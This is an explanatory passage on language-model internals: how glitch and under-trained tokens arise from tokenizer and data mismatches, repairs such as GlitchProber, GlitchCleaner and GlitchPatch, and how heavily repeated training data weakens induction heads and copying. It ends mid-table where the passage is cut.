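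Another error came from wtf_wikipedia, a program that parses Wikipedia's source text. That text often marks a country with a short code that the site displays as a flag, and the parser turns these codes into emoji. The emoji for the English flag consists of a black flag followed by six invisible characters, five of which spell "gbeng", for Great Britain and England, and the parser produced it incorrectly. A mistake like this can repeat on every page that lists English footballers, so it becomes frequent in the processed text although hardly anyone would type it. Land submitted a correction, *Fix incorrect representation of English flag*, which the parser's maintainers merged.

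That correction can help only future datasets. A model that already has a token for the wrong string keeps it.

### Two versions of the same tokenizer

The decoding check exposed a different type of error, a mismatch between the vocabulary and the software around it. Cohere's Command R model had emoji in its vocabulary that its tokenizer could never produce. Such entries take up space in the embedding matrix but are never used.

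In Google's Gemma, the affected tokens were HTML tags, the codes that structure web pages. Developers usually load a model through the software library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The library often has two implementations of a tokenizer, "slow" and "fast", which should give identical results. Land, posting as sanderland, reported in *Tokenizer inconsistencies in GemmaTokenizerFast* that Gemma's two did not.

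The example was the tag "tbody", which marks the body of a table. Gemma's vocabulary has a single token, number 172, for the whole tag, including its angle brackets. Google's own tokenizer, SentencePiece, used this token. The slow version tokenized the tag correctly, but the fast version split it into an opening bracket, the word "tbody" and a closing bracket joined to the next punctuation mark.

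This is nearly the reverse of the SolidGoldMagikarp problem. If Google trained Gemma with SentencePiece, as seems likely, the model had learned the tag's token, but anyone using the fast version gave the model a sequence it had seldom or never seen in training. Google replied that the latest version of the library fixed the discrepancy. *Fix tokenizer*, a separate correction to the model's files submitted by pcuenq, also went into the Gemma repository.

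Yi-9B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, had the same fault. In *Tokenizer inconsistencies related to HTML tags*, sanderland reported that the slow version of its tokenizer encoded a heading tag as one token and the fast version as four. A developer replied that the tokenizer did not support the fast version, and promised to consider the suggestion of disabling it for the next release. Another participant found that the program that converts a slow tokenizer into a fast one ignored a long list of tokens, including the tags, that the developers had added by hand.

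In Stability AI's StableLM 2, the slow version of the tokenizer was the faulty one. The fast version splits numbers into digits, so "351" becomes three tokens. In *lack of digit splitting in slow version of tokenizer*, sanderland showed that the slow version skipped this rule and returned a single token, number 18113. The rule presumably exists because the developers split digits during training. If so, the model had never seen the single token, and anyone who used the slow version would have sent ordinary numbers to untrained embeddings. That would be more serious than having an untrained token for an obscure Reddit username. As a temporary fix, the maintainer changed the model's settings to force the fast version.

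These repairs changed a few lines of software or configuration and involved no retraining. The people who made them could check the result by comparing two lists of token numbers. Nobody seems to have measured how much the errors had hurt the models' answers, so the practical benefit is harder to judge.

### What developers can do

Land and Bartolo draw several recommendations from these cases:

- Prepare text in exactly the same way for the tokenizer, for training and for use, down to details such as tabs and line endings.
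- Build the tokenizer from data that resembles the model's training data, especially for a new model.
- After building a tokenizer, decode and re-encode every entry to find unreachable ones.
- If there is a fast and a slow version, check that they agree.
- Leave out byte values that cannot occur in valid text, and don't include the same byte twice.
- Look for under-trained tokens after a small trial run, while it's still cheap to change the tokenizer or the data.

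The comparison of GPT-J with GPT-NeoX supports the advice about matching data. The advice about trial runs is probably the most useful for large developers, because a vocabulary is very hard to change once the expensive training run begins.

### Embedding norms in gpt-oss

Anyone can apply the norm indicator to a model with published weights, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. They use essentially the same vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5, with about 200,000 tokens. The following month, an independent analyst examined the norms of the gpt-oss embeddings.

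About 936 tokens had very short embeddings, with norms around 2. The longest embedding, for " accordingly", had a norm of 246.7. Most of the tokens with short embeddings were reserved control tokens. The group also included the bytes F5 to FF (in hexadecimal), which never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. The weight-decay account predicts short embeddings for unused tokens like these.

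One entry was a sequence of five bytes that make no sense together. The analyst suggested that the first two bytes are the Chinese character for "border" in GBK, an older encoding, and the last three are the character for "gate" in UTF-8. If so, the tokenizer was trained on text that mixed the two encodings, but the model was not.

Surprisingly, among tokens with characters outside the basic English set, many of the longest embeddings belonged to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites. One advertising phrase had a norm of 212.4, close to the 233.2 of the word "The". If the model had never seen these tokens, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings too.

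To test which of the Chinese tokens the models could recognize, the analyst took about 50 with the longest embeddings and asked each of several models to translate each one four times. Of the 49 tokens listed in the results, gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models, identified 10 in all four attempts and 26 in none. Claude 4, the control, was always right, so the phrases can be understood.

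A long embedding therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has learned what the token means. A search that starts with the shortest embeddings, as Land and Bartolo's does for untied models, would miss those 26 tokens. One commenter objected to reading much into norms, because many factors influence them. They said the weight-decay explanation holds only if the embeddings are untied and the decay is separate from the gradient, and they wanted ablations before drawing conclusions. The analyst didn't establish why the spam tokens have such long embeddings.

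The translations are better evidence about the training data. If a model can translate a phrase that has its own token, it has almost certainly seen that token in training. The analyst concluded that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 and gpt-oss on phrases from adult websites. The phrases could have come from GitHub, the code-sharing site, instead of the websites themselves, because some repositories list such phrases for content filters to block and others are spam. The phrases that the models recognized tended to have more search hits on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is consistent with GitHub being a source, but a phrase that is common on GitHub may be common everywhere.

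### Chinese spam in GPT-4o's vocabulary

These tokens entered OpenAI's vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024. In *Speculating LLMs’ Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of six experts reviewed GPT-4o's tokens of more than two Chinese characters and labelled 773 as "polluted". Of these, 459 concerned online gambling and 219 adult content.

The share this represents is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, over 23 percent of the long Chinese tokens relate to pornography or gambling. Its results table gives 46.6 percent for all polluted tokens, which implies a much smaller total than the 3,500 long tokens mentioned in the text. The definition of "polluted" is also broad. It covers anything undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese, including phrases as harmless as "watch online".

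The contrast with other vocabularies is still large. Using a language model they had trained for the task, Zhang and colleagues found 118 polluted tokens in BLOOM's vocabulary, 48 in Qwen's, 17 in DeepSeek-V3's, one in Gemma's and none in GPT-4's older vocabulary. They suggest that OpenAI built GPT-4's vocabulary from cleaner text, but a vocabulary with few long Chinese tokens of any kind would give the same result.

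They then asked OpenAI's models to explain and to repeat both normal and polluted tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Explain normal | Explain polluted | Repeat normal | Repeat polluted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

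By comparison, GPT-4-turbo repeated all of the same phrases. It has the older vocabulary, so its tokenizer splits them into smaller, more familiar tokens. It still lost 14 points when explaining the phrases, so some of the difficulty comes from their obscurity, but the tokens probably account for the rest of the gap.

Zhang and colleagues suppose that the newer models saw these tokens often in pretraining but not in the later stages of training, so the models associate them with each other and little else. As support, they offer one news page from mC4, a public collection of web text, which can illustrate the idea but not prove it. One gambling phrase appears 67 times on that page, at the top and bottom of an otherwise normal article.

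They also tried to work backwards from a token's number to its frequency. BPE adds frequent strings first, so low numbers generally mean common strings. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$F(i) = e^{a}\, i^{\,b},$$

where $F(i)$ is the frequency of token number $i$, and $a$ and $b$ come from tokenizers they had built on public datasets. In a test on mC4, the method put the polluted share of the Chinese text at 3.13 percent, against a true value of 2.14 percent. That is adequate for a rough estimate.

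For GPT-4o, they used token number 185,946, the name of a Japanese pornographic actress. They estimated that web pages related to her made up about 0.5 percent of the Chinese training data. When they mixed such pages into the Pile at that rate and built a new tokenizer, the name became token number 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o.

They add that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello", token number 188,633. On their curve, two tokens with numbers that close should have almost the same frequency. The 2.6 factor seems to come mainly from a later formula that weights tokens by length, since the name has five characters and the greeting has two.

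A more basic problem with applying the estimate to GPT-4o's training data is that a token's number depends only on the text used to build the tokenizer. That text can differ greatly from the model's training data, as it did for GPT-J and OLMo. OpenAI may have filtered out much of the spam after building the vocabulary, which would also help explain why its models learned so little about these phrases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the estimate without access to OpenAI's data.

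OpenAI may still be using this vocabulary. In an experiment by William Liu, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models gave identical token counts on all 31 test texts. Willison, who cited the experiment in *15 posts tagged “tokenization”*, wrote in 2026 that OpenAI had not confirmed which tokenizer GPT-6 uses.

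## Repairing glitch tokens in the tokenizer, in the weights and at run time

Developers can change a vocabulary freely only before they train the model. Afterwards they can correct what the model computes for a faulty token, or stop the token from reaching the model.

### Vocabularies with fewer leftovers

Matching the tokenizer's training data to the model's probably helps most, as the comparison of GPT-J with GPT-NeoX suggests. Even then, some tokens left over from the merging process remain, and several BPE variants try to deal with them.

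Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, give "entucky" as an example. BPE creates this token on the way to "Kentucky" and then hardly ever uses it. Their variant, Picky BPE, checks after each merge whether the two parts are still useful on their own. For a part $x_1$ that has just merged with $x_2$, it computes

$$\mathrm{IoS}(x_1) = \frac{f(x_1, x_2)}{f(x_1)},$$

where $f(x_1, x_2)$ is how often the pair occurs and $f(x_1)$ is how often $x_1$ occurs at all. If the ratio reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, Picky BPE removes $x_1$ and uses the free place for another merge. Suppose "entucky" occurs 1,000 times, 970 of them after "K". The ratio is 0.97, so the token goes. A fragment like "ould", which several common words share, survives until most of those words have tokens of their own.

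The removed tokens were mostly rare, and in a model trained with ordinary BPE they had embeddings with small norms, which suggests under-training. Translation quality stayed about the same or improved slightly, and texts needed no more tokens than before. Chizhov and colleagues tested only translation because they lacked the computing power to train a large language model.

In *Scaffold-BPE*, Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested a similar idea on language models with up to 6.7 billion weights. Their tokenizer uses leftovers as intermediate steps in building longer tokens but never passes them to the model. For example, it can use "zona" to build "Arizona", but it splits any "zona" that remains at the end into "zon" and "a". About 6 percent of the tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary were leftovers.

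The largest model scored 18.86 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 15.63 percent for the same design with ordinary BPE. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the score rose only from 60.57 to 61.19 percent. Some of the improvement may come from the more useful tokens that filled the free places in the vocabulary. The benchmarks don't measure how many glitch tokens the change prevented.

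BPE-dropout (2020) keeps the vocabulary unchanged but skips merges at random when splitting the training text, so the same word appears in different pieces and the model gets more training on rare fragments. In an English–German translation test by Lian and colleagues, it raised the score from 29.31 to 29.50. Scaffold-BPE reached 29.76, and combining the two gave 29.78.

None of these variants would have kept " SolidGoldMagikarp" out of the vocabulary. The complete username was presumably frequent in the tokenizer's data, so the token wasn't a leftover. Splitting the model's training text differently doesn't help either if that text hardly contains the name.

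### What counts as a glitch token

To repair a finished model, developers need a list of faulty tokens, and its length depends heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo typically confirmed 0.1 to 1 percent of a vocabulary as under-trained. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, which counts a token as a glitch if the model fails even one of three tasks: repeating the token, spelling it with hyphens between the letters and counting its characters. They found 7,895 glitch tokens across seven models with three different vocabularies.

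Many of these failures involve ordinary strings. Llama-2-7B-chat counted 7 characters in "Bitmap", which has 6, and the 13B version counted 11 in "findViewById", which has 12. A model receives each of these strings as a single token ID, which doesn't show its letters, so it can use a word correctly and still miscount them. The list of symptoms even includes GPT-4's refusal to repeat an offensive word.

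Two other results suggest that most of these tokens are not under-trained. The tokens made up more than 2 percent of the text in three public collections of instructions and chats, a large share for strings that are supposed to be rare in training text. The two Llama-2 models have the same vocabulary but shared only about a third of their glitch tokens. If a mismatch between vocabulary and training text were the main cause, the overlap should be larger.

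*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied the three tests to every vocabulary entry of ten models. The table shows how the count for four of the models grows with each added test.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
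| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |

Spelling and counting therefore explain nearly half of Llama-3.1-8B's rate, but repetition failures alone are still about nine times Land and Bartolo's upper figure. Much of that gap is probably due to the different criteria. Land and Bartolo count a token only if the model gives it a low probability in all of several prompts, whereas in the ten-model test one wrong answer to one prompt is enough. The ten-model test also includes control tokens and fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo treat separately. The rate also partly reflects general ability, since the larger Llama model fails less often with the same vocabulary.

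Testing a whole vocabulary is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. GlitchHunter, a search tool by Li and colleagues, relies on glitch tokens lying close together in embedding space. It groups neighbouring tokens, tests each group for failures and continues searching only in groups where it finds some. This cut the search time by about 80 percent. *GlitchMiner* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction especially uncertain.

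### Repairs inside the model

In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared the activations that normal and glitch tokens produce. They classified tokens as glitch tokens based solely on whether the model failed to repeat them, and found 6,425 among the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2-7B-chat. Attention weights and MLP activations differed between the two groups, most clearly in the later layers.

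GlitchProber repairs glitch tokens by pushing the MLP activations back towards normal. It uses a sample of normal tokens to find the neurons (single numbers computed inside an MLP) that are active for more than 99 percent of them and the neurons that are active for none. When the model reads a known glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant to the first group and divides the second group by another constant. In Llama-2 it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32, because changes very close to the output made the repair worse.

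The method repaired 50.06 percent of glitch tokens on average across five models, from 37.60 percent in Mistral-7B to 62.58 percent in Llama-2. So the unusual activations are at least part of the cause of the failures. But the changes damaged other abilities. Llama-2's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3 to 41.7 percent.

Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse. After training on 3,000 examples of repeating tokens, the same model scored 22.9 percent on MMLU, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Fan, Li and Li (2026) also fine-tuned Llama-2 in *GlitchCleaner*, and its score fell much less, from 46.38 to 42.34 percent, so the damage depends on how the model is fine-tuned.

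GlitchCleaner confines the training to a small add-on. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + \lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,AB.$$

Here $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, which is 4, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The gate $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. The add-on sits in the MLPs of the later layers, where activations of normal and glitch tokens differ most. It increases the number of weights by less than 0.1 percent.

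Fan and colleagues report that GlitchCleaner repaired 86.88 percent of glitch tokens on average and slowed Llama-2 only from 66.3 to 62.8 tokens per second, compared with 11.8 tokens per second for their version of GlitchProber. The repair rate is hard to interpret because they trained the add-on with the same tokens and the same repetition request that they used to find the failures, and a model can learn to repeat a token without learning what it means.

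*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced GlitchEdit, which needs no training. The method mixes a glitch token's embedding with the embeddings of one to ten normal tokens near it, tries different proportions, and keeps the change only if the model's behaviour passes a check. Since this is a one-time edit, the model runs as fast as before. In a model with tied embeddings, however, the edit also changes how the model scores the token as output.

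### Swapping the token for an equivalent sequence

The string of a glitch token often causes no trouble when it is split into other tokens. Tang and colleagues deleted the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer would leave its parts separate, but this made the models worse.

In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but BPE needs it to form the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then fails the tests on that word as well.

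The same thing happens across a whole vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens and 106,230 normal ones. Deleting the merge rules of all the glitch tokens repaired 36.82 percent of them (about 8,100) but broke 9.73 percent of the normal tokens (about 10,300), so the glitch rate rose from 17.17 to 18.91 percent.

GlitchPatch does not change the merge rules, so "Infrastructure" keeps its single token. The tokenizer runs as usual, and GlitchPatch replaces the token ID for "rastructure" with a sequence of IDs for exactly the same text only if "rastructure" remains as a token in the tokenizer's output.

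The difficult part is choosing the sequence, and GlitchPatch does this in advance for each token. It considers the ways to assemble the string from normal tokens, ranks them with a quick estimate and tests up to eight of them in 12 prompts. It gives each candidate the score

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

where $N_{\text{fix}}$ counts the prompts that the replacement fixes, $N_{\text{reg}}$ those that it breaks, $m_+$ those that the model passed with the original token, and $\Delta$ the extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passed 4 of the 12 prompts. A replacement that adds two tokens, fixes six prompts and breaks none scores 0.495. If it breaks one, its score falls to −0.005, and GlitchPatch rejects it because the minimum is 0.05. The best candidate must then pass four further prompts.

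Simple splitting rules do much worse than this search. In Qwen3.8-27B, splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes repaired at most 51 percent of them, while GlitchPatch repaired 87.5 percent. About 5 percent of that model's glitch tokens have no equivalent sequence, mostly because they are very short.

Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 85.10 percent of glitch tokens on average and reduced the mean glitch rate from 14.88 to 2.27 percent. By design, GlitchPatch never replaces a normal token, so none got worse in the tests. Tang and colleagues also tested the rival repairs on the same models. For five of the models, they added more practical tasks: answering questions about names, copying text exactly and completing identifiers in code.

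| Repair | What it changes | Repaired, in its makers' test | Repaired, in the GlitchPatch test | Correct on practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 45.2% |
| GlitchProber | MLP activations | 50.06% | 24.63% | 46.8% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | | 58.39% | 51.9% |
| GlitchCleaner | MLP weights, through an add-on | 86.88% | 70.73% | 57.9% |
| GlitchPatch | Token numbers | 85.10% | 85.10% | 67.8% |

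GlitchProber and GlitchCleaner both did worse here than in their developers' tests. Differences in models, prompts and settings may explain the drop. The broader definition of a glitch token doesn't explain it, because their rates are slightly lower still when only repetition counts. Detection tools show the same pattern. GlitchHunter found 63.20 percent of glitch tokens in its developers' test and 26.52 percent in the one by Zhang and colleagues. GlitchPatch's lead may also shrink when another group tests it.

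The practical tasks are probably the better guide, and on them GlitchPatch still leaves about a third of the answers wrong. But it did best of the repairs without using activations, while GlitchProber, the repair based most directly on comparing them, did worst. This suggests that repairing a model doesn't require understanding its activations.

GlitchPatch needs a new table of replacements whenever the model or tokenizer changes. Building one took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs. Using GlitchPatch also requires control over the token IDs that enter the model, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

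### Glitch tokens in 2026 models

Open models released in 2026 still fail these tests often, at rates of 11.86 percent for Qwen3.8-27B, 13.20 percent for GLM-4.7-Flash and 18.42 percent for the small Gemma-4-E4B. Some model families seem to be improving. Fan and colleagues found 2,539 glitch tokens in one version of Mistral-7B and 1,020 in a later one, counting only repetition failures and excluding tokens that the tokenizer can't produce. They credit the drop to larger and broader training data. None of these figures measures how many of the tokens are under-trained.

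The evidence for the leading closed models is weaker. Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, citing one online report for each. The GPT-5 report is the analysis of gpt-oss's embeddings, which found tokens that the open models could not translate. Judging by its title, the GPT-6 report is a bug report about an endless repetition loop, which can have causes other than glitch tokens.

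*Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post about Claude, describes a glitch that does not involve an under-trained token. A short prompt pointing to text "below", where there was none, made the model write what looked like another user's message. When asked, Claude attributed the new text to the user. The post suggests that the model took the prompt as unfinished and continued it. Asking for a "story" or a "math proof" below produced a story or a proof, so the model evidently understood the words.

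One commenter wondered whether a special character was involved, and another suspected that the model had confused its role with the user's. Nobody identified a token that the model could not read.

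## Repeated training data and the damage to induction heads

Glitch tokens come from strings that a model meets too rarely in training. Text that a model meets too often can cause a different kind of damage, which reaches the attention heads. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on data that contained a small part many times over. The models became much worse at copying from earlier in the same text, and the researchers linked this to induction heads, which do such copying. (Some models also break down when a prompt repeats one word many times, but that is a different phenomenon, which comes up under massive activations.)

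### How an induction head works

Suppose a tokenizer splits the name "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters". A text contains the name once, continues with other words, and has now reached "Pot" again, so its tokens follow the pattern A B … A. Two heads in different layers work together to predict B:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before and adds information about it to the residual stream. The vector at "ters" now encodes that "Pot" comes before it.
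2. At the second "Pot", the induction head, in a later layer, has a query that matches keys encoding "preceded by Pot". Most of its attention therefore goes to "ters", and its output raises the logit of "ters" as the next token.

The mechanism needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. A one-layer model can only approximate it with rules for particular tokens, such as making "ters" more likely after "Pot" if "ters" has already occurred. An induction head works for any pair of tokens, even a random one.

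Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used random tokens to define these heads. They show the model a random sequence twice and check two properties. The head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula for the first property. For a random sequence of $n$ tokens, usually 50, shown twice, it is

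$$\text{prefix-matching score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\;i-n+1},$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$. At position 51, which repeats token 1, the score counts the attention to token 2. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly scores between 0.01 and 0.02.

Induction heads form early in training, at the same time as models get sharply better at in-context learning, the use of earlier tokens to better predict later ones. When Olsson and colleagues switched the heads off in small models, much of that ability disappeared, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) later reported that ablating 1 percent of these heads substantially reduced learning from examples in the prompt. How much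 induction heads contribute is still in dispute, since Aoyama and colleagues cite work that credits a different set of heads with this kind of learning.

### A small part of the data, many times over

Hernandez and colleagues trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90 percent of the tokens came from text the model saw only once, and 10 percent came from a small sample it saw repeatedly. They varied the sample's size but kept its share at 10 percent, so the sample could be, for example, 1 percent of the total seen 10 times or 0.01 percent seen 1,000 times. In other runs, repeated text made up anywhere from 1 to 90 percent of the tokens. The largest models had about a billion parameters (weights), about a thousand times as many as the smallest.

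The researchers also trained control models of various sizes on unique text to measure the expected loss at each size. They could then express damage as a reduction in effective size, which is the size of the control model with the same loss as the damaged model.

A model with 800 million parameters, trained with 0.1 percent of the data repeated 100 times, performed about as well as a control model with 340 to 400 million parameters. If the repeated tokens had merely been useless, the model would have lost only a tenth of its training data, and its performance would have dropped much less.

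Both fewer and more repeats did less harm. The worst range depended on the model's size $N$, and power laws described its two edges, where the damage was half as large as at the peak:

$$E_{\text{low}} \approx 4.2 \times 10^{6}\, N^{-0.56}, \qquad E_{\text{high}} \approx 5.1 \times 10^{7}\, N^{-0.50}.$$

For a model with 800 million parameters, the range is about 43 to 1,800 repeats. Performance degrades at fewer repeats in larger models. The individual fits were noisy, and the trend became clear only after the researchers averaged over many runs.

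The damage peaked where the training loss on the repeated text approached zero, meaning the model had nearly memorized it. In the runs with 90 percent repeated data, the loss on new text fell, rose in the middle of training and then fell again, a pattern known as double descent.

### The copying test and the head scores

To measure copying, Hernandez and colleagues repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row and computed each model's loss on the result. A model that copies well should have low loss after the first copy. When repeated data made up only 3 percent of the training data, at the worst number of repeats, some models copied only as well as control models a third of their size. On ordinary text, the same repetition in training reduced effective size by at most a factor of 1.15.

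At the peak of the damage, two-layer models trained on 50 percent repeated data completely failed to copy. Their loss did not fall from one copy of the paragraph to the next. The result was nearly the same for a passage a tenth as long, so the models had trouble with copying rather than with long texts.

Individual predictions show the same weakness. For the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, a one-layer control model assigned "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot", while the model trained on repeated data assigned it less than 4 percent. The invented word "unDursleyish" tested looser copying in two-layer models, because "Dursley" had appeared before but never in that form. The control model assigned "ley" a probability of 68 percent, and the model trained on repeated data assigned it 0.4 percent.

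The prefix-matching score connects this behaviour to the induction heads. With 3 percent repeated data, the score fell on average to the level of a control model about 1.47 times smaller. That is again more than the factor of 1.15 for ordinary text, but the evidence is weaker than for copying, because the score suffered disproportionately only at the smaller shares of repeated data, while copying did so at every share.

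The researchers also split each logit in a two-layer model into the contributions of individual heads, to find out whether the induction head had become weaker or other heads were interfering with it. They found only slight signs of each.

Because Hernandez and colleagues controlled the repetition, their experiment shows that it caused the higher loss, worse copying and lower head scores. But the links between these effects are correlational. To show that weaker induction heads caused the copying failures, someone would have to repair the heads in a damaged model and see whether copying recovered. One-layer models can't contain induction heads, yet they also became worse at copying, which is a reason for caution.

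### Does memorization crowd out the heads?

The explanation that Hernandez and colleagues propose is that memorizing the repeated text uses up capacity that general abilities need. They support it with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, one with 400 million has about 2.2, and memorized text has a loss near 0. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth of its data and handles the rest like a model half its size, its average training loss is

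$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

which is slightly less than 2.0. Training could therefore favour this outcome even though it makes the model worse on new text. The peak would lie in the middle because a tiny sample takes little space to memorize, while a model can't memorize a large sample from a few passes.

The calculation shows that the trade would lower the training loss, but it doesn't show that memorization needs so much capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that models can store about 3.64 bits per parameter, or 2.9 billion bits for 800 million parameters. The repeated sample had 100 million tokens. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to about 2.9 bits per token, so memorizing the sample should take about 290 million bits, a tenth of the model's capacity. The damage, however, was equivalent to losing half the model. The capacity estimate comes from synthetic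 data, and models may store real text much less efficiently after 100 passes. Still, lack of capacity alone seems unlikely to explain damage this large.

A newer experiment points to another possible cause. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) again repeated a tenth of the training tokens, in models of 34 to 344 million parameters, but gave larger models more data, as developers now do. The loss again peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. At that peak, repetition raised the loss by only 1 to 4 percent, but at this stage of training even small improvements take a lot of computation. The largest model did only as well as one trained without repetition on two thirds of the computation.

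They then reproduced the peak in linear regression, which has no attention heads. Their regression uses only some of the features that determine the answer, so the missing features act as noise. Across ten independent examples, this noise partly cancels out, and its sum has ten times the variance of one example's noise. Ten copies of one example all contain the same noise, so the sum has a hundred times the variance, and the regression fits some of the noise as if it were a pattern. A few copies have little effect. With very many copies, the regression fits the repeated examples almost exactly, and its error on new examples partly falls again.

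This doesn't prove that repeated data harms language models for the same reason, and Chudnovsky and colleagues did not measure induction heads. But the peak in overall loss can arise without any attention heads, so it isn't evidence of a conflict between memorization and particular heads.

The most direct test of displacement used a far simpler network. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to compress 10,000 input features into as few as two numbers and then reconstruct them. The networks stored individual examples when the dataset was small and learned general features when it was large, typically five features arranged as a pentagon. In a comment published with the paper, the independent researcher Adam Jermyn described adding copies of one example to a dataset of 30,000. Two or three occurrences changed nothing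 notable, but with five, the example replaced one of the five general features. By changing the data and examining the network's internals, Jermyn showed the kind of competition that Hernandez and colleagues had in mind. It is unknown whether this happens to induction heads in a real language model.

Other results are evidence against a simple trade-off between memorization and generalization. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the two develop in parallel, with most memorization mechanisms forming early in training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) presents a training method that isolates memorization. The method closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories, while keeping the benefit of the repetition for new stories. At least in that setting, the benefit didn't depend on fully memorizing the repeated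 stories.

Repetition can even help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers to look up a token's partner in a list of pairs, a task that an induction head solves. The ability appeared up to four times sooner when the relevant token occurred several times in the same list, and up to twice as soon when some tokens were queried more often than others across lists. Too much repetition led to shortcuts that failed on new lists. Aoyama and colleagues found a similar effect of repetition in real text. Induction heads became stronger as more passages contained the same pair of words twice, and did not form when too few passages did.

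These results concern repetition within a passage or of single tokens, whereas Hernandez and colleagues repeated whole stretches of training text. The difference may matter because a word pair that recurs within a passage rewards copying from the context, but a model that has memorized the whole passage can predict the pair without copying. Memorization would then weaken the pressure to maintain induction heads even if the model had capacity to spare, though nobody seems to have tested this.

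### Deduplication was already common

Developers were wary of repeated data before the induction-head results. Hernandez and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that removing duplicates improves language models, and the developers of DeepMind's Gopher model, who found benefits from removing both exact and near duplicates. Training for a single epoch, or pass over the data, was also usual by then, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

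The 2022 experiment added measurements of how the damage depends on model size and the number of repeats. Developers can also watch for a warning sign it identified, a training loss near zero on the repeated text. The paper cautioned against showing a model high-quality sources such as Wikipedia too many times, although the repeated text in the experiment was a random sample. None of this advice depends on the findings about attention heads, since the damage can be measured with the ordinary test loss.

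The benefit of deduplication also varies. *FictionalQA* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as showing that careful deduplication reduces memorization and often improves performance. However, Muennighoff and colleagues saw no improvement from it across 19 language tasks. Large public datasets are now aggressively deduplicated, but Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that near-copies and reworded templates remain.

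### Why a few passes over all the data do little harm

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the entire dataset instead of a small part. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They describe the value of repeated data with the formula

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

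where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ the number of passes after the first, and $D'$ the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful. The constant $R^{*}$ came out at about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 passes' worth of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5.

*Galactica* (2022), the report on a model for scientific text, had already called a similar result unexpected given the 2022 experiment. The table shows how different the conditions were.

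| Study | Model size | Repeated text | Passes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and colleagues | 800 million | 100 million tokens | 100 | Like a model half the size or smaller |
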